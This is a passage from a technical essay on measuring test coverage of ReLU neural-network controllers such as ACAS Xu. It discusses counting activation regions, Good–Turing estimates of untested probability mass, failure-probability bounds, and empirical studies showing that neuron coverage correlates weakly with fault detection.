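| 4 | $2.2 \times 10^{15}$ | 8.9 million | 5.03 million |

The heuristic is within a factor of two throughout, while the upper bound for four layers is about 450 million times too high.

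For 300 neurons and five inputs, $N^5/5!$ is about 20 billion. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate of the number of activation regions in networks of that size over the whole input space. The number for ACAS Xu may differ, because its weights come from training on a particular table and its inputs are limited to a box.

### Enumerating the regions exactly

An exact count has to come from the weights of the actual network. Gaines and Bi use a search that moves from each region to its neighbors:

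1. Run the network on any permitted input and record the activation pattern.
2. Write the region as linear inequalities, one for each neuron, and add the limits of the input set.
3. Find the region's facets, which are its flat sides. To test one neuron's inequality, loosen it slightly, keep all the others, and solve a linear program that pushes as far as possible in that direction. If the solution passes the original limit, the inequality forms a facet. If not, the other inequalities already enforce it.
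4. Cross each facet by switching its neuron. This gives the pattern of the neighboring region. The formulas in later layers change, so recompute their inequalities.
5. Put any new pattern in a queue, and repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty.

On the small controller, a search that starts at (−0.5, −0.5) begins in the region defined by $x_1 \le 0$, $x_2 \le 0$ and $x_1 + x_2 \le 1.8$. Only the first two inequalities form facets, because the sum can't exceed zero while they hold. Crossing these facets leads to the regions where only $h_1$ or only $h_2$ is active, and both border the region where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are active. In that region the sum can reach 2 at the corner of the square, so $x_1 + x_2 = 1.8$ is a facet, and crossing it leads to the triangle. The triangle's only neighbor is the region the search just left, so the search ends with five regions.

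The search finds every region if the input set is convex and the arithmetic is exact, because a straight line from the starting point to a point inside any other region stays in the input set and can be shifted slightly so that it crosses one facet at a time. If the input set consists of several separate pieces, the search needs a starting point in each piece.

Each region of an ACAS Xu network requires 300 linear programs, one per neuron. Gaines and Bi prove that, except for special choices of weights, the average region in the whole input space has at most $2d$ neighbors, where $d$ is the number of inputs. ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, so the average region has at most ten neighbors, and on average at least 290 of the 300 linear programs find no facet.

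*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this work. Its method enumerates the regions of the first layer, divides each one separately using the second layer, and continues layer by layer. Regions with different parents never overlap, so many processors can work at once without sharing a list of visited patterns. For each new region, a small linear program finds the center of the largest ball that fits inside, and the Quickhull algorithm then finds all the region's facets at once.

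### The largest exact counts

Serra and colleagues published what they describe as the first exact counts for trained networks, which had only 22 hidden neurons. The figures below show how much the methods have improved since then. All the times are from Yarbrough and colleagues, who used a 64-core processor.

| Network | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Regions | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lunar Lander (reinforcement learning) | 8 | 128 | 734 | 4.6 s |
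| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 39,835 | 8.0 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 2 | 1,064 | 280,217 | 77.6 s |
| Rejoin (reinforcement learning) | 8 | 512 | 6,370,164 | 940.2 s |

On the ACAS Xu network, the tool by Gaines and Bi took 1,212 seconds, and RPM, an earlier tool by Vincent and Schwager, took 350. Neither tool finished TaxiNet or Rejoin within an hour.

The largest count by number of regions comes from *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions* (Drammis, Berwick and colleagues, 2024), which enumerated more than 100 million regions in image classifiers with two hidden layers of up to 15 neurons each. These networks have hundreds of inputs, so $2^N$ is a much better guide to the number of regions than it is for a controller. With 30 neurons, there are about 1.07 billion possible patterns. Enumerating the regions of one of the largest networks took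 32,768 tasks averaging 43 seconds each, or about four hours of work for 99 processes. Adding two neurons per layer increased both the number of regions and the running time roughly tenfold.

The ACAS Xu count is about 500,000 times smaller than the heuristic's 20 billion, but Yarbrough and colleagues don't state which input domain it covers or which of the 45 networks they used. If the domain is a small box, the two figures don't conflict. The Lunar Lander network suggests how much the choice of domain could matter. It has eight inputs and 128 neurons, the same as a house-price network that Gaines and Bi analysed over its whole input space. They stopped after 8 million regions because a full count was infeasible. The two networks were trained differently, but that alone seems unlikely to explain why the Lunar Lander count is 734 and the other is more than 8 million.

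If an ACAS Xu network had 20 billion regions in its input set, the new method would need about 47 days to count them at the speed it achieved on the smaller count. All 45 networks would take almost six years on one such machine. That is a lot of computing time, but it might be feasible for a certification project with more machines. Counting would quickly become impossible for networks with more inputs. Counting linear regions is #P-complete even with one hidden layer, which makes an efficient general method very unlikely. Yarbrough and colleagues cite *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) for this result. The formula for one layer doesn't contradict it, because the formula is exact only for hyperplanes in general position.

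Whether a count is exact also depends on numerical precision. The one-layer networks in the clustering experiments should all have had 6,885 regions, but Gaines and Bi report an average of 6,884.87, so a few searches probably missed a region. Yarbrough and colleagues skip any region too thin to hold a ball of a minimum radius. They also report that RPM returns wrong results when many hyperplanes meet at one point, as can happen in networks without biases. For a safety argument, the applicant should state the tolerance and preferably compare the results of two tools.

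The applicant also has to state whether the tool counts activation regions or linear regions. A linear region is a connected set of inputs on which the network uses one formula, and it can contain several activation regions. For example, if every neuron in a later layer is inactive, the output is constant regardless of which earlier neurons are active. Hanin and Rolnick show that a network never has more linear regions than activation regions, so dividing the number of activation patterns by the number of linear regions could give a score above 100%.

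### Choosing the denominator

Take the four tests on the small controller that hit its four large regions and miss the triangle. The score depends on what the tester divides by:

| Denominator | Number | Score of the four tests | Highest possible score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patterns that the tests produced | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Regions that overlap the input square | 5 | 80% | 100% |
| Regions in the whole plane | 7 | 57% | 71% |
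| All on/off combinations | 8 | 50% | 62.5% |

Dividing by the patterns seen so far gives 100% by construction, even for a single test. A less obvious version of the mistake is to collect patterns from a large simulation and report the share of them that the test set reaches. That score can fall below 100%, but it still leaves out every region that the simulation missed. (Estimating how much a sample missed is a separate statistical problem, which the next section covers.)

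Dividing by an upper bound has the opposite problem, because it understates coverage. Suppose tests on an ACAS Xu network produce 30,000 different patterns. Divided by the upper bound of $1.8 \times 10^{38}$, the score is effectively zero, and would be even with a billion patterns. Divided by 20 billion, it is 0.00015%. Divided by 39,835, it is 75%, if all the tests lie in the domain that count covers.

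*Expressivity Saturation* (2026) counts the regions along random lines through the input space and divides by the most the architecture allows, which is the product of $n_l + 1$ over layers of $n_l$ neurons. This is a reasonable way to measure how much of its capacity a network uses, but it would be a poor coverage score. With three layers of 32 neurons, the product is 35,937. Hanin and Rolnick found roughly 96 regions along a line in trained networks of that size, so tests that hit every region on the line would score about 0.3%.

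If an exact count is infeasible, the number of regions found by an unfinished search still gives a lower limit on the total number of regions, and therefore an upper limit on coverage. In the house-price network, 10,000 test inputs could hit at most 10,000 of more than 8 million regions, so region coverage over the whole input space would be below 0.125%. An authority can rely on this upper limit without knowing the total. If no such limit is available, the applicant should report the number of distinct patterns and omit the percentage.

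A search that finishes can easily supply a point inside each region, because it has to confirm that each region exists. Running the network on those points gives 100% region coverage, so once the number of regions is known, the score is weak evidence of how well the tests were designed. In the small controller's triangle, the center of the largest circle that fits is at about (0.94, 0.94), where the command is 1.77, above the limit of 1.5. A test there exposes the fault, but only because so much of the triangle is unsafe. If the limit were 2, the test would pass although the command still reaches 3. Since the inequalities and the formula for every region are already available, the applicant would do better to prove the requirement region by region.

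The applicant can also restrict the search to regions that matter for one requirement. In *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) do this for barrier certificates, which are functions whose zero level separates the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones. They find one region that the zero level passes through, then follow the zero level into neighboring regions, ignoring the rest of the input space. For the small controller, the equivalent is to list the regions where the command passes through 1.5. The triangle is the only such region, and finding it proves that the command exceeds the limit for some permitted inputs.

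### What changes the count

The count holds only for one set of weights and one input set. The narrower ODD from the previous section limits both inputs of the small controller to 0.85, which excludes the triangular region. Coverage from the same four tests, placed at $(\pm 0.5, \pm 0.5)$, then rises from 80% to 100%. An applicant could therefore raise a poor score by narrowing the ODD, without running new tests.

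Retraining changes the count even if the architecture stays the same. The networks that Gaines and Bi trained with five inputs and four layers of four neurons had an average of 1,207 regions, with a standard deviation of 1,154. Wider networks varied less relative to their average, and with layers of 16 neurons the standard deviation was about a fifth of the average.

Pruning, which removes weights or neurons to make a network smaller, can merge regions. Removing $h_3$ from the small controller leaves four.

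The effect of quantisation, which stores the numbers with fewer digits, is harder to predict. If an engineer rounds every weight and constant in the small controller to the nearest half, the only change is that −1.8 becomes −2. The third neuron never becomes active, which leaves four regions and makes the controller safe. Rounding to the nearest quarter gives −1.75 instead. There are still five regions and the four tests still score 80%, but the highest command rises from 3 to 3.5. If the hardware also rounds the values between layers, the network is no longer exactly affine within a region, and the inequalities describe it only approximately. The applicant therefore has to count regions for the weights that will run on the aircraft, and allow separately for rounding in the hardware.

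## Estimating what a finite test set has missed

An exact region count doesn't show how often the controller will enter each region. A tester who draws inputs at random can estimate the total probability of the regions that no test entered, even without that count. The basic calculations assume that every test is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. For the small controller, we assume that this distribution is uniform over the square.

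### Regions that no test hits

One test misses a region of probability $p$ with probability $1 - p$, so $n$ independent tests all miss it with probability

$$(1 - p)^n.$$

The corner triangle has $p = 0.005$. The chance of missing it is 61% with 100 tests, 8% with 500 and 0.7% with 1,000. A 99% chance of hitting it requires 919 tests, or in general about $4.6/p$.

Reaching every region takes many more tests, because most later tests land in regions that earlier tests have already reached. If there are $R$ equally likely regions, about $R \ln(R/\delta)$ tests are enough to keep the chance of missing any of them below $\delta$. One ACAS Xu network has exactly 39,835 regions, so with $\delta$ at 1%, about 605,000 tests would be enough. The rough estimate for networks of that size is 20 billion regions, which would take about 570 billion tests. Equal probabilities are the best case. Real regions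 differ greatly in size, and a single region with a probability of one in a billion takes about 4.6 billion tests to reach with 99% probability.

### Regions that tests hit but do not check

The small controller passed all five tests that gave it full region coverage, one in each region, with the last at (0.91, 0.91). The command exceeds its limit in about 51% of the triangle, so a test placed there at random would still pass about 49% of the time.

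With random testing, a campaign can end in three ways:

| Random tests | No test hits the triangle | Tests hit the triangle and all pass | At least one test fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 60.6% | 16.9% | 22.5% |
| 500 | 8.2% | 19.7% | 72.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 7.1% | 92.2% |
| 2,000 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 99.4% |

The third column shows the dangerous outcome for a coverage criterion, because region coverage is 100% and the tests have found no failure in the unsafe controller. This outcome is more likely with 500 tests than with 100. After 1,000 tests, the chance of having seen no failure is 7.8%, and nearly all of it comes from campaigns that hit the triangle.

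A tester who stops as soon as coverage reaches 100% does much worse. The triangle is almost always the last region the tests reach, after about 200 tests on average, so the tester usually stops with only one test there. The unsafe controller passes about 49% of the time.

Requiring several tests per region helps, but the number needed depends on how much of the region is unsafe. Seven random tests in the triangle reduce the chance of missing this fault to below 1%. If the limit on the command were 2.9 instead of 1.5, only 0.23% of the triangle would be unsafe, and it would take about 2,000 random tests there to get below 1%.

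### The Good–Turing estimate

The missing mass is the probability that the next input, drawn as the tests were, falls in a region that no test has hit. It seems impossible to estimate without knowing what the tests missed, but I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a way. Let $f_1$ be the number of activation patterns that exactly one test produced. Their estimate is

$$\hat{M} = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

*Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) explains the estimate $f_1/n$ as a leave-one-out calculation. The calculation leaves out each test in turn and checks whether any of the other $n - 1$ tests produced the same pattern. If none did, the omitted test would have added a new pattern to theirs. The fraction of tests for which this happens is the share whose pattern is unique, which is $f_1/n$.

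The formula can also be checked directly. Exactly one test hits region $r$ with probability $n p_r (1 - p_r)^{n-1}$, so the average value of the estimate is

$$\sum_r p_r (1 - p_r)^{n-1}.$$

The average missing mass after $n$ tests is the same sum with $n$ as the exponent. On average, the estimate is therefore too high by at most $1/n$.

Being right on average doesn't make it right in any one campaign. Take 100 random tests on the small controller. The four large regions receive many tests each, so only the triangle can produce a unique pattern. There are three cases:

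| Tests in the triangle | Probability | Estimate | True missing mass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60.6% | 0 | 0.5% |
| One | 30.4% | 1% | 0 |
| Two or more | 9.0% | 0 | 0 |

The estimate averages 0.304% and the missing mass 0.303%. But whenever the triangle is still missing, the estimate is zero.

*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error between $0.6080/n$ and $0.6179/n$. The typical error is therefore at most about $0.79/\sqrt{n}$, which is 7.9 percentage points for 100 tests and 0.08 points for a million.

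An authority would probably want an upper limit with a stated confidence. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) reproduces a theorem, credited to McAllester and Ortiz and to Berend and Kontorovich, that the missing mass exceeds its average by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon^2 n}$. The count $f_1$ is similarly stable, because replacing one test changes it by at most two. Combining the two facts gives, with at least 95% confidence,

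$$M \le \frac{f_1}{n} + \frac{4.64}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The margin is under half a percentage point for a million tests but almost 15 points for 1,000, so an estimate of zero from 1,000 tests is weak evidence.

### Why the estimate suits patterns better than neurons

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought this estimate to software testing by treating a test campaign as a survey of species. Each test input is a specimen, and the path it takes through the program is its species. Activation patterns fit this model well because each input produces exactly one pattern.

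The estimate $f_1/n$ doesn't work for neurons, because one test can activate hundreds of them. If the first test on the small controller is at (0.92, 0.92), three neurons have been active exactly once, so $f_1/n$ is 3, which can't be a probability. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes the same problem in ordinary programs. In its example, the 100th test enters a part of the program with very long paths, and the estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21.

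The revised estimate counts the tests that covered at least one item no other test covered, instead of counting those items. On eight benchmark programs, its median error was a fifth of the original estimate's. A tester who reports neuron coverage should use the revised version. For activation patterns, the two versions are identical.

### Missing mass is not the probability of failure

Böhme argues that if no test has exposed an error, the estimate is also an upper bound on the probability that the next input exposes one. Böhme counts the inputs in each species that expose an error as a separate species, so an unseen error is an unseen species.

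That step matters a great deal for activation regions. Once the tests have hit all five regions of the small controller, the probability of a new pattern is zero, but the probability of a failure is still 0.26%. If several tests have hit the safe half of the triangle, $f_1$ is zero under either way of counting, so the estimate is also zero. The failure probability is then within the estimate's statistical error.

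The missing mass of patterns measures how often the controller will use a formula that no test has used. If every region were either entirely safe or entirely unsafe, a small missing mass would also bound the probability of failure. But in a ReLU network, a limit on the output can divide a region into safe and unsafe parts, as it does in the triangle. A tested formula can therefore still give a bad command, and the missing mass doesn't measure how often that will happen.

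### Few regions or little probability

Testers often plot the number of distinct patterns against the number of tests and stop when the curve flattens. A flat curve shows that further tests rarely produce new patterns, but an enormous number of patterns may remain unseen.

Suppose a network has 20 billion equally likely regions and the tester runs a million tests. Only about 25 tests repeat an earlier pattern, and region coverage is 0.005%. About 999,950 patterns occur exactly once, so the estimated missing mass is 99.995%, which matches the true value. Testing is clearly unfinished, because almost every test still finds a new pattern.

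Now suppose that 10,000 common regions share 99.9% of the probability equally and that 20 billion rare regions share the remaining 0.1% equally. A million tests almost certainly hit all the common regions, along with about 1,000 of the rare ones. The last 100,000 tests add only about 100 regions to a total of nearly 11,000, so the curve looks flat. Region coverage is only about 0.00006%, but the untested regions hold only about 0.1% of the probability, which the Good–Turing estimate again gives correctly.

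Böhme also describes ways to estimate the total number of species. One of them, Chao1, uses the number of patterns seen exactly twice, $f_2$, as well as the total number of distinct patterns $S$:

$$\hat{R} = S + \frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2}.$$

With a million tests and 20 billion equally likely regions, $f_2$ is about 25 and the formula returns about 20 billion, give or take a fifth. In the uneven case, no rare pattern is likely to occur twice, so Chao1 uses a different formula, $S + f_1(f_1 - 1)/2$, which gives about 510,000. An applicant who divided $S$ by this estimate would report a region coverage of 2.2%, roughly 39,000 times the true value. Böhme presents Chao1 as a lower bound on the number of species, so dividing by it gives only an approximate upper bound on region coverage.

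Whether a missing mass of 0.1% is acceptable depends on how often the controller runs and on what happens in the missing regions. ACAS Xu issues one advisory per second, so if its inputs in service followed the test distribution, 0.1% would mean an average of 3.6 advisories per hour from formulas that no test had used. Rarely used regions may also be the more dangerous ones, since they probably include those that handle near-collisions.

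*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) proposes weighting each operating state by the consequences of an error there. This makes sense for states an engineer can list in advance, but the weights for activation regions nobody has seen are unknown, and the sample gives no way to estimate them.

### Measurements of unseen patterns

Counting the distinct activation regions that a test set reaches is easy, but published counts seem to be rare. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) reports one of the clearest, as part of a check that a trained network of width 1,024 is not simply an affine function. Across five training runs, 2,000 held-out inputs landed in an average of 1,988.2 distinct regions.

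The number of unique patterns follows approximately from that figure. Every pattern that isn't unique accounts for at least two tests, so

$$f_1 \ge 2 \times 1{,}988.2 - 2{,}000 = 1{,}976.4.$$

The estimated missing mass is therefore at least 98.8%, with a typical error of at most about 1.8 percentage points. The next input will almost certainly have a pattern that none of the 2,000 tests had, so a list of covered patterns will apply to very few of the inputs such a network receives.

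This network is not a controller, and a small ACAS Xu network could have a much lower missing mass. An applicant should measure that mass before proposing region coverage as a criterion, since a million evaluations of such a small network should take only minutes.

Pal and colleagues measured a related quantity for operating states instead of activation patterns. They report that about 95% of the probability lies in states with fewer than five samples, both for data from wearable motion sensors and for 275 hospital admissions. Requiring more than one sample per state is a good idea because a single test is rarely enough to check a state.

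However, Pal and colleagues computed the published figures by treating each state's share of the sample as its true probability, so the figures aren't really Good–Turing estimates. Their method gives unsampled states a probability of zero, so the missing mass would always be zero. At a threshold of five, it counts samples whose state occurs at most four times, whereas leave-one-out counts those whose state occurs at most five times, so the correction can only raise the 95%.

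The choice of states also affects such figures. Pal and colleagues split one set of 14 activities into 78 states by adding sensor tilt and movement intensity, which increased the share of probability in poorly sampled states. Activation regions have an advantage because the network's weights define them, so an applicant can't merge them to improve the result.

### Tests chosen to raise coverage

Gradient search and concolic testing choose each input based on what earlier tests reached, so their tests aren't independent draws. Böhme states that the species model does not apply to tools that design every test to follow a new path.

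The small controller shows why. Five tests, one designed for each region, produce five different patterns, so the estimated missing mass is 100% even though the tests have covered every region. The estimate can also be too low, which is worse for safety. Suppose the tester places a pair of neighboring tests around each of the four points $(\pm 0.5, \pm 0.5)$. Every observed pattern then occurs twice, so the estimate is zero, but no test has reached the triangle. An applicant could get an estimate of zero on any network by adding a near-copy of every test.

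Most fuzzing tools, which generate large numbers of inputs automatically, fall between random and fully designed testing. AFL, the tool in Böhme's experiments, keeps any input that finds a new path and makes small changes to it to generate more inputs. Each discovery makes neighboring paths easier to find, so the probability of reaching them changes during the campaign, an effect Böhme calls adaptive bias.

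In a testing campaign on an image-processing library, statement coverage was 70.5% after 10 minutes. The statistical forecast for 15 minutes was 71.7%, but actual coverage was 83.3%. The number of paths found seemed to be leveling off at about 3,000 just before the six-hour mark, then rose sharply. The estimated total was eventually 5,408 paths. A tester who had stopped at the plateau would have missed a large part of the program.

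Böhme found that the bias shrinks in long campaigns, because the tool changes its behavior less often as discoveries become rare. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) introduced estimators designed for adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, but Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues have since written that coverage feedback still prevents accurate estimates of the maximum coverage a campaign can reach.

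For a neural network controller, a second set of tests avoids the difficulty. The tester collects patterns by any method, freezes the list, and then draws new random inputs. The number of new inputs whose patterns are not on the list follows a binomial distribution. If all 1,000 new inputs have patterns on the list, the missing mass is at most 0.3% with 95% confidence. This limit is far tighter than the general Good–Turing limit for 1,000 tests, and it holds however the tester chose the original inputs. If the list lacked the triangle, about five of the 1,000 new inputs would reveal the omission.

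### Tests along a trajectory

Controllers are often tested in simulated encounters, which produce one input per time step. Successive inputs are similar and often share an activation pattern. A pattern that occurs in only one encounter can therefore appear many times in the records, which makes the Good–Turing estimate too low.

Pananjady and colleagues analyze a simple model in which, at each step, the system stays in its current state with probability $1 - p$ and otherwise jumps to a random one. If the number of states is large compared with the number of steps and $p$ is at most 1/4, the average missing mass is at least 75%, but the average estimate of it is at most $p$. More data from the same process doesn't remove the error if the number of states is still large compared with the number of steps.

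In the model with 20 billion equally likely regions and a 90% chance of staying in the same region each second, a million seconds of simulation contain only about 100,000 jumps. The true missing mass is therefore above 99.999%. A pattern occurs exactly once only if the system jumps into a region and leaves it one second later. This happens for $0.1 \times 0.1$ of the records, so the correlation between records lowers the estimate of the missing mass to about 1%.

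Pananjady and colleagues correct for this by leaving out a window of records close together in time instead of one record. The tester counts a pattern as unique if it appears in no record outside that window. The mean squared error is then roughly proportional to the mixing time divided by $n$, where the mixing time is the number of steps until the system's state barely depends on its starting point.

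If the encounters are independent, a simpler solution is to take one randomly chosen record from each, although this greatly reduces the sample. The 1.97 million VerticalCAS records in the earlier coverage study can't count as 1.97 million independent tests. Pal and colleagues' wearable-sensor data have a similar problem, because successive five-second windows in one of their two data sets overlap by half.

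### Tests that do not resemble operation

The missing mass depends on how the tester draws inputs. Böhme limits every estimate to inputs the testing tool can generate, and compares this limit to a survey of rain forests that leaves out Madagascar, which has many species found nowhere else.

If tests are drawn evenly from the small controller's square, a test set that misses the triangle has a missing mass of 0.5%. Suppose the controller is then used in a system where both inputs usually stay between 0.8 and 1. The triangle fills half of that smaller square, so the missing mass in operation is 50%, which is 100 times higher even though the network and the tests are the same.

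That factor is also the largest possible in this example, because each input between 0.8 and 1 is 100 times as likely in operation as in testing. More generally, if no set of inputs is more than $c$ times as likely in operation as in testing, then the missing mass in operation is at most $c$ times the missing mass in testing. An applicant who can justify a value of $c$ can still use the estimate. If the tests left out part of the operating range completely, no finite $c$ exists.

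### Limits on the failure probability

The most useful limit for independent tests doesn't involve activation patterns. If each input fails with probability $q$, all $n$ tests pass with probability $(1 - q)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $q$ gives the 95% upper limit after a campaign with no failures:

$$q \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This limit appears as the "Rule-of-3" in *MC^2* (2022), a paper on fuzzing. After 1,000 clean tests, the failure probability is at most 0.3%. The small controller's failure probability is 0.26%, so it could pass 1,000 tests despite its fault. Showing that a failure probability is below one in a million takes about 3 million clean tests, and one in a billion takes about 3 billion.

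The limit is the same whether the tests hit one region or a thousand, so a high coverage score doesn't improve it. But knowing the regions can help the tester target suspicious ones. Suppose the tester draws 300 inputs uniformly from the triangle and all of them pass. With 95% confidence, at most 1% of the triangle is then unsafe. Since the triangle has a probability of 0.5%, it contributes at most 0.005% to the overall failure probability. Tests spread over the whole square would need about 60,000 clean results to support a limit that low. On the actual controller, the 300 tests would almost certainly expose the fault. This method works well for a few suspicious regions whose probabilities are known, but it requires a very large number of tests if thousands of regions each need their own.

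The network must also be final before the tester draws the inputs. If a test fails and the engineers retrain the network until the same 1,000 tests pass, the limit no longer applies, because the tests have influenced the network. Choosing the best of several networks causes a milder version of the problem. With ten candidates, the tester can correct for this by dividing the permitted 5% chance of error among them, which raises the limit from about $3/n$ to $5.3/n$.

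### How recent control papers use these limits

In *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities*, Malik, Tariq and Akhtar (2026) estimated the set of starting states from which a controller can bring a vehicle onto a path without breaking its constraints. After fixing the estimates, they drew a million random states for each of three cases and ran a simulation from each state to see whether it was safe. In each case, they found one unsafe state inside the estimate. They concluded with 99.9999% confidence that the unsafe states inside each estimate occupy at most 0.0017% of the box they sampled.

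This is a good model for reporting a test campaign because it includes the sampling distribution, the confidence and the one failure. The percentage needs care because it refers to the whole box, while the estimates for the quadrotor fill only around a tenth of it. As a share of those estimates, the limit could be up to about nine times higher.

They also use a scenario bound, which allows the tester to adjust one setting after seeing the results. On the small controller, the tester could run $N$ random tests, find the failing test with the smallest value of $x_1 + x_2$, and restrict the controller to inputs with a smaller sum. Some failing inputs may remain below the new limit. The probability that they make up more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the original input distribution is at most

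$$(1 - \varepsilon)^N.$$

After 1,000 tests, the tester can be 95% confident that the remaining failing inputs have a probability of at most 0.3%, the same figure as for a test campaign with no failures. The tester must choose the rule for adjusting the limit before running the tests.

Malik and colleagues apply this bound to the share of states that fail a short-term check of whether the system is moving towards its target. They warn that even if few states fail the check, many trajectories could pass through them later, so the share of unsafe starting states can be much larger. For this reason, they simulated complete trajectories in their direct test. The same problem arises with advisories. If 0.1% of advisories are wrong and each encounter contains 40 advisories, up to 4% of encounters could include a wrong one.

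None of these limits rules out a small set of unsafe inputs. *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026) extends the results of random tests to every input by assuming a Lipschitz constant, but its margin shrinks only as $N^{-1/(d+2)}$ for $N$ tests and $d$ state variables. For the smaller robot arm in the paper, which has ten state variables, halving the margin takes 4,096 times as many tests.

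## Checking whether higher coverage finds more faults

The limits on failure probability in the previous section don't depend on how many regions the tests reach. A coverage score can therefore help an authority only if test sets with higher scores find more faults than others of the same size. Researchers have been testing this since 2017, mostly on image classifiers. The early results looked favourable, but most later ones don't.

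### What a useful result would look like

On the small controller, region coverage predicts which test sets find the fault. About 39% of campaigns with 100 random tests reach all five regions, and 57% of those expose the fault. The remaining 61% of campaigns reach 80% coverage and can't expose the fault because they have no test in the triangle. An authority that required full coverage would reject only campaigns that missed the fault, but 43% of the campaigns it accepted would also have missed it.

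Whether higher coverage finds more faults depends on where the fault is. Suppose a second requirement calls for a command of at least 0.1 whenever $x_1 + x_2$ is below −1.8. The controller outputs 0 there, so every test in that corner fails. The corner is the same size as the triangle, but it is part of a region that almost every campaign reaches. Campaigns with full region coverage find this second fault 39.2% of the time, and campaigns with 80% coverage find it 39.6% of the time, so higher coverage does not make finding it more likely.

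A careless comparison of campaigns of different sizes would still show a strong link between coverage and fault detection. Going from 100 tests to 1,000 raises average region coverage from 88% to 99.9% and the chance of finding the second fault from 39% to 99%, but both increase only because there are more tests.

### Early results in favour

Pei and colleagues argued that neuron coverage is a demanding measure. All 10,000 test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, gave their three digit-recognition networks neuron coverage of only 57.7% to 83.6%. They also found that rewarding coverage during test generation made the resulting images more varied. Neither result shows that test sets with higher coverage find more faults.

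DeepGauge came closer to testing whether higher coverage finds more faults. It added adversarial examples to ordinary test sets and found that most of its coverage measures rose. But the original tests stayed in the set, and an item stays covered once a test has covered it, so the scores couldn't have fallen. A fair comparison would have added the same number of ordinary images to a second copy of the set. Sun and colleagues found adversarial examples with their MC/DC-style criteria, but this is also weak evidence, because their method favoured finding such examples whatever the coverage target.

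*DeepHunter* (2018) describes a tool that uses a coverage measure to guide how it mutates images. Its developers generated tests on one of three versions of each network and checked whether those tests ranked the other two in their known order of quality. They largely did, even though every version had classified the starting images correctly. Coverage-guided tests can therefore be used to distinguish a better network from a worse one. An authority has a different problem, because it has only one network and must judge the tests.

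### Larger experiments on image classifiers

The finer coverage measures divide a network's behaviour into an enormous number of cells. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li and colleagues (2019) found adversarial examples throughout these cells, while natural images were very sparse. A search designed to produce adversarial examples will probably find some in whichever cells the coverage target directs it to, so its success is weak evidence that raising coverage helps find faults.

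Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, ran one of the most thorough experiments, using six image classifiers and two steering networks, which turn a camera image into a steering angle. Each of their 2,095 test sets had 100 images, so size couldn't explain differences between them. They altered the images with two standard attacks. Carlini–Wagner (CW) looks for a small change that makes the network wrong, and projected gradient descent (PGD) increases the network's error as much as possible within a fixed limit on the change. To vary neuron coverage, they added a term to each attack that rewards even activation across a layer.

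A fault was an altered image that the network got wrong. For the steering networks, the angle was divided into 25 intervals of 2°, each treated as a class. A change of 0.1° can therefore count as a fault if it crosses a boundary, while a change of 1.9° may not.

With eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds, there were 64 possible correlations between neuron coverage and the share of attacks that succeeded. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means none. Only two of the 64 were strongly positive, and 33 were negative. Both strong results came from the same network and the same attack. These are some of the correlations for the CW attack:

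| Network | Threshold 0 | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten-layer digit classifier | −0.67 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| ResNet56 photo classifier | −0.46 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| DenseNet121 photo classifier | −0.83 | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.13 |
| DAVE2 steering network | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.21 |

On the digit classifier, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.2 changes the relationship between coverage and faults found from fairly strong and negative to strong and positive. An authority couldn't base a pass mark on a relationship whose direction depends on a setting the applicant chooses.

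The experiment by Harel-Canada and colleagues shows that pushing neuron coverage up is an unreliable way to find more faults. Their conclusion that higher coverage leads to fewer detected defects seems too strong, because some of their 33 negative correlations are as weak as −0.04 and the term that raises coverage competes with the attack. On average, attacks succeeded 65% of the time without this term and 35% at its highest weight. Raising coverage also tended to make the images less natural; 44 of 64 correlations were in that direction.

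Other studies from those years mostly agree:

- *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports only a limited correlation between coverage and robustness.
- *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports corner-case behaviour that testers could still find after reaching 100% neuron coverage.
- Yan and colleagues asked in 2020 whether coverage helps developers improve a network. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated their work and found that quality didn't rise with coverage. Retraining on examples that raised coverage was no better than retraining on other examples.
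- *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) kept test-set size fixed within each comparison. It covered seven criteria, six combinations of model and data, and five sizes, for a total of 210 configurations. Significant positive correlations with the number of faults were rare, and no criterion showed them consistently.

*Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) is more favourable. It found that structural measures and measures that don't depend on network structure complement each other, which supports using coverage alongside other evidence. Usman and colleagues, whose networks included TinyTaxiNet, concluded that many structural measures are insensitive to defect detection. They planned to develop measures based on activation patterns instead, which is sensible but doesn't show that pattern coverage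 does better.

### Test-set size and unusual inputs

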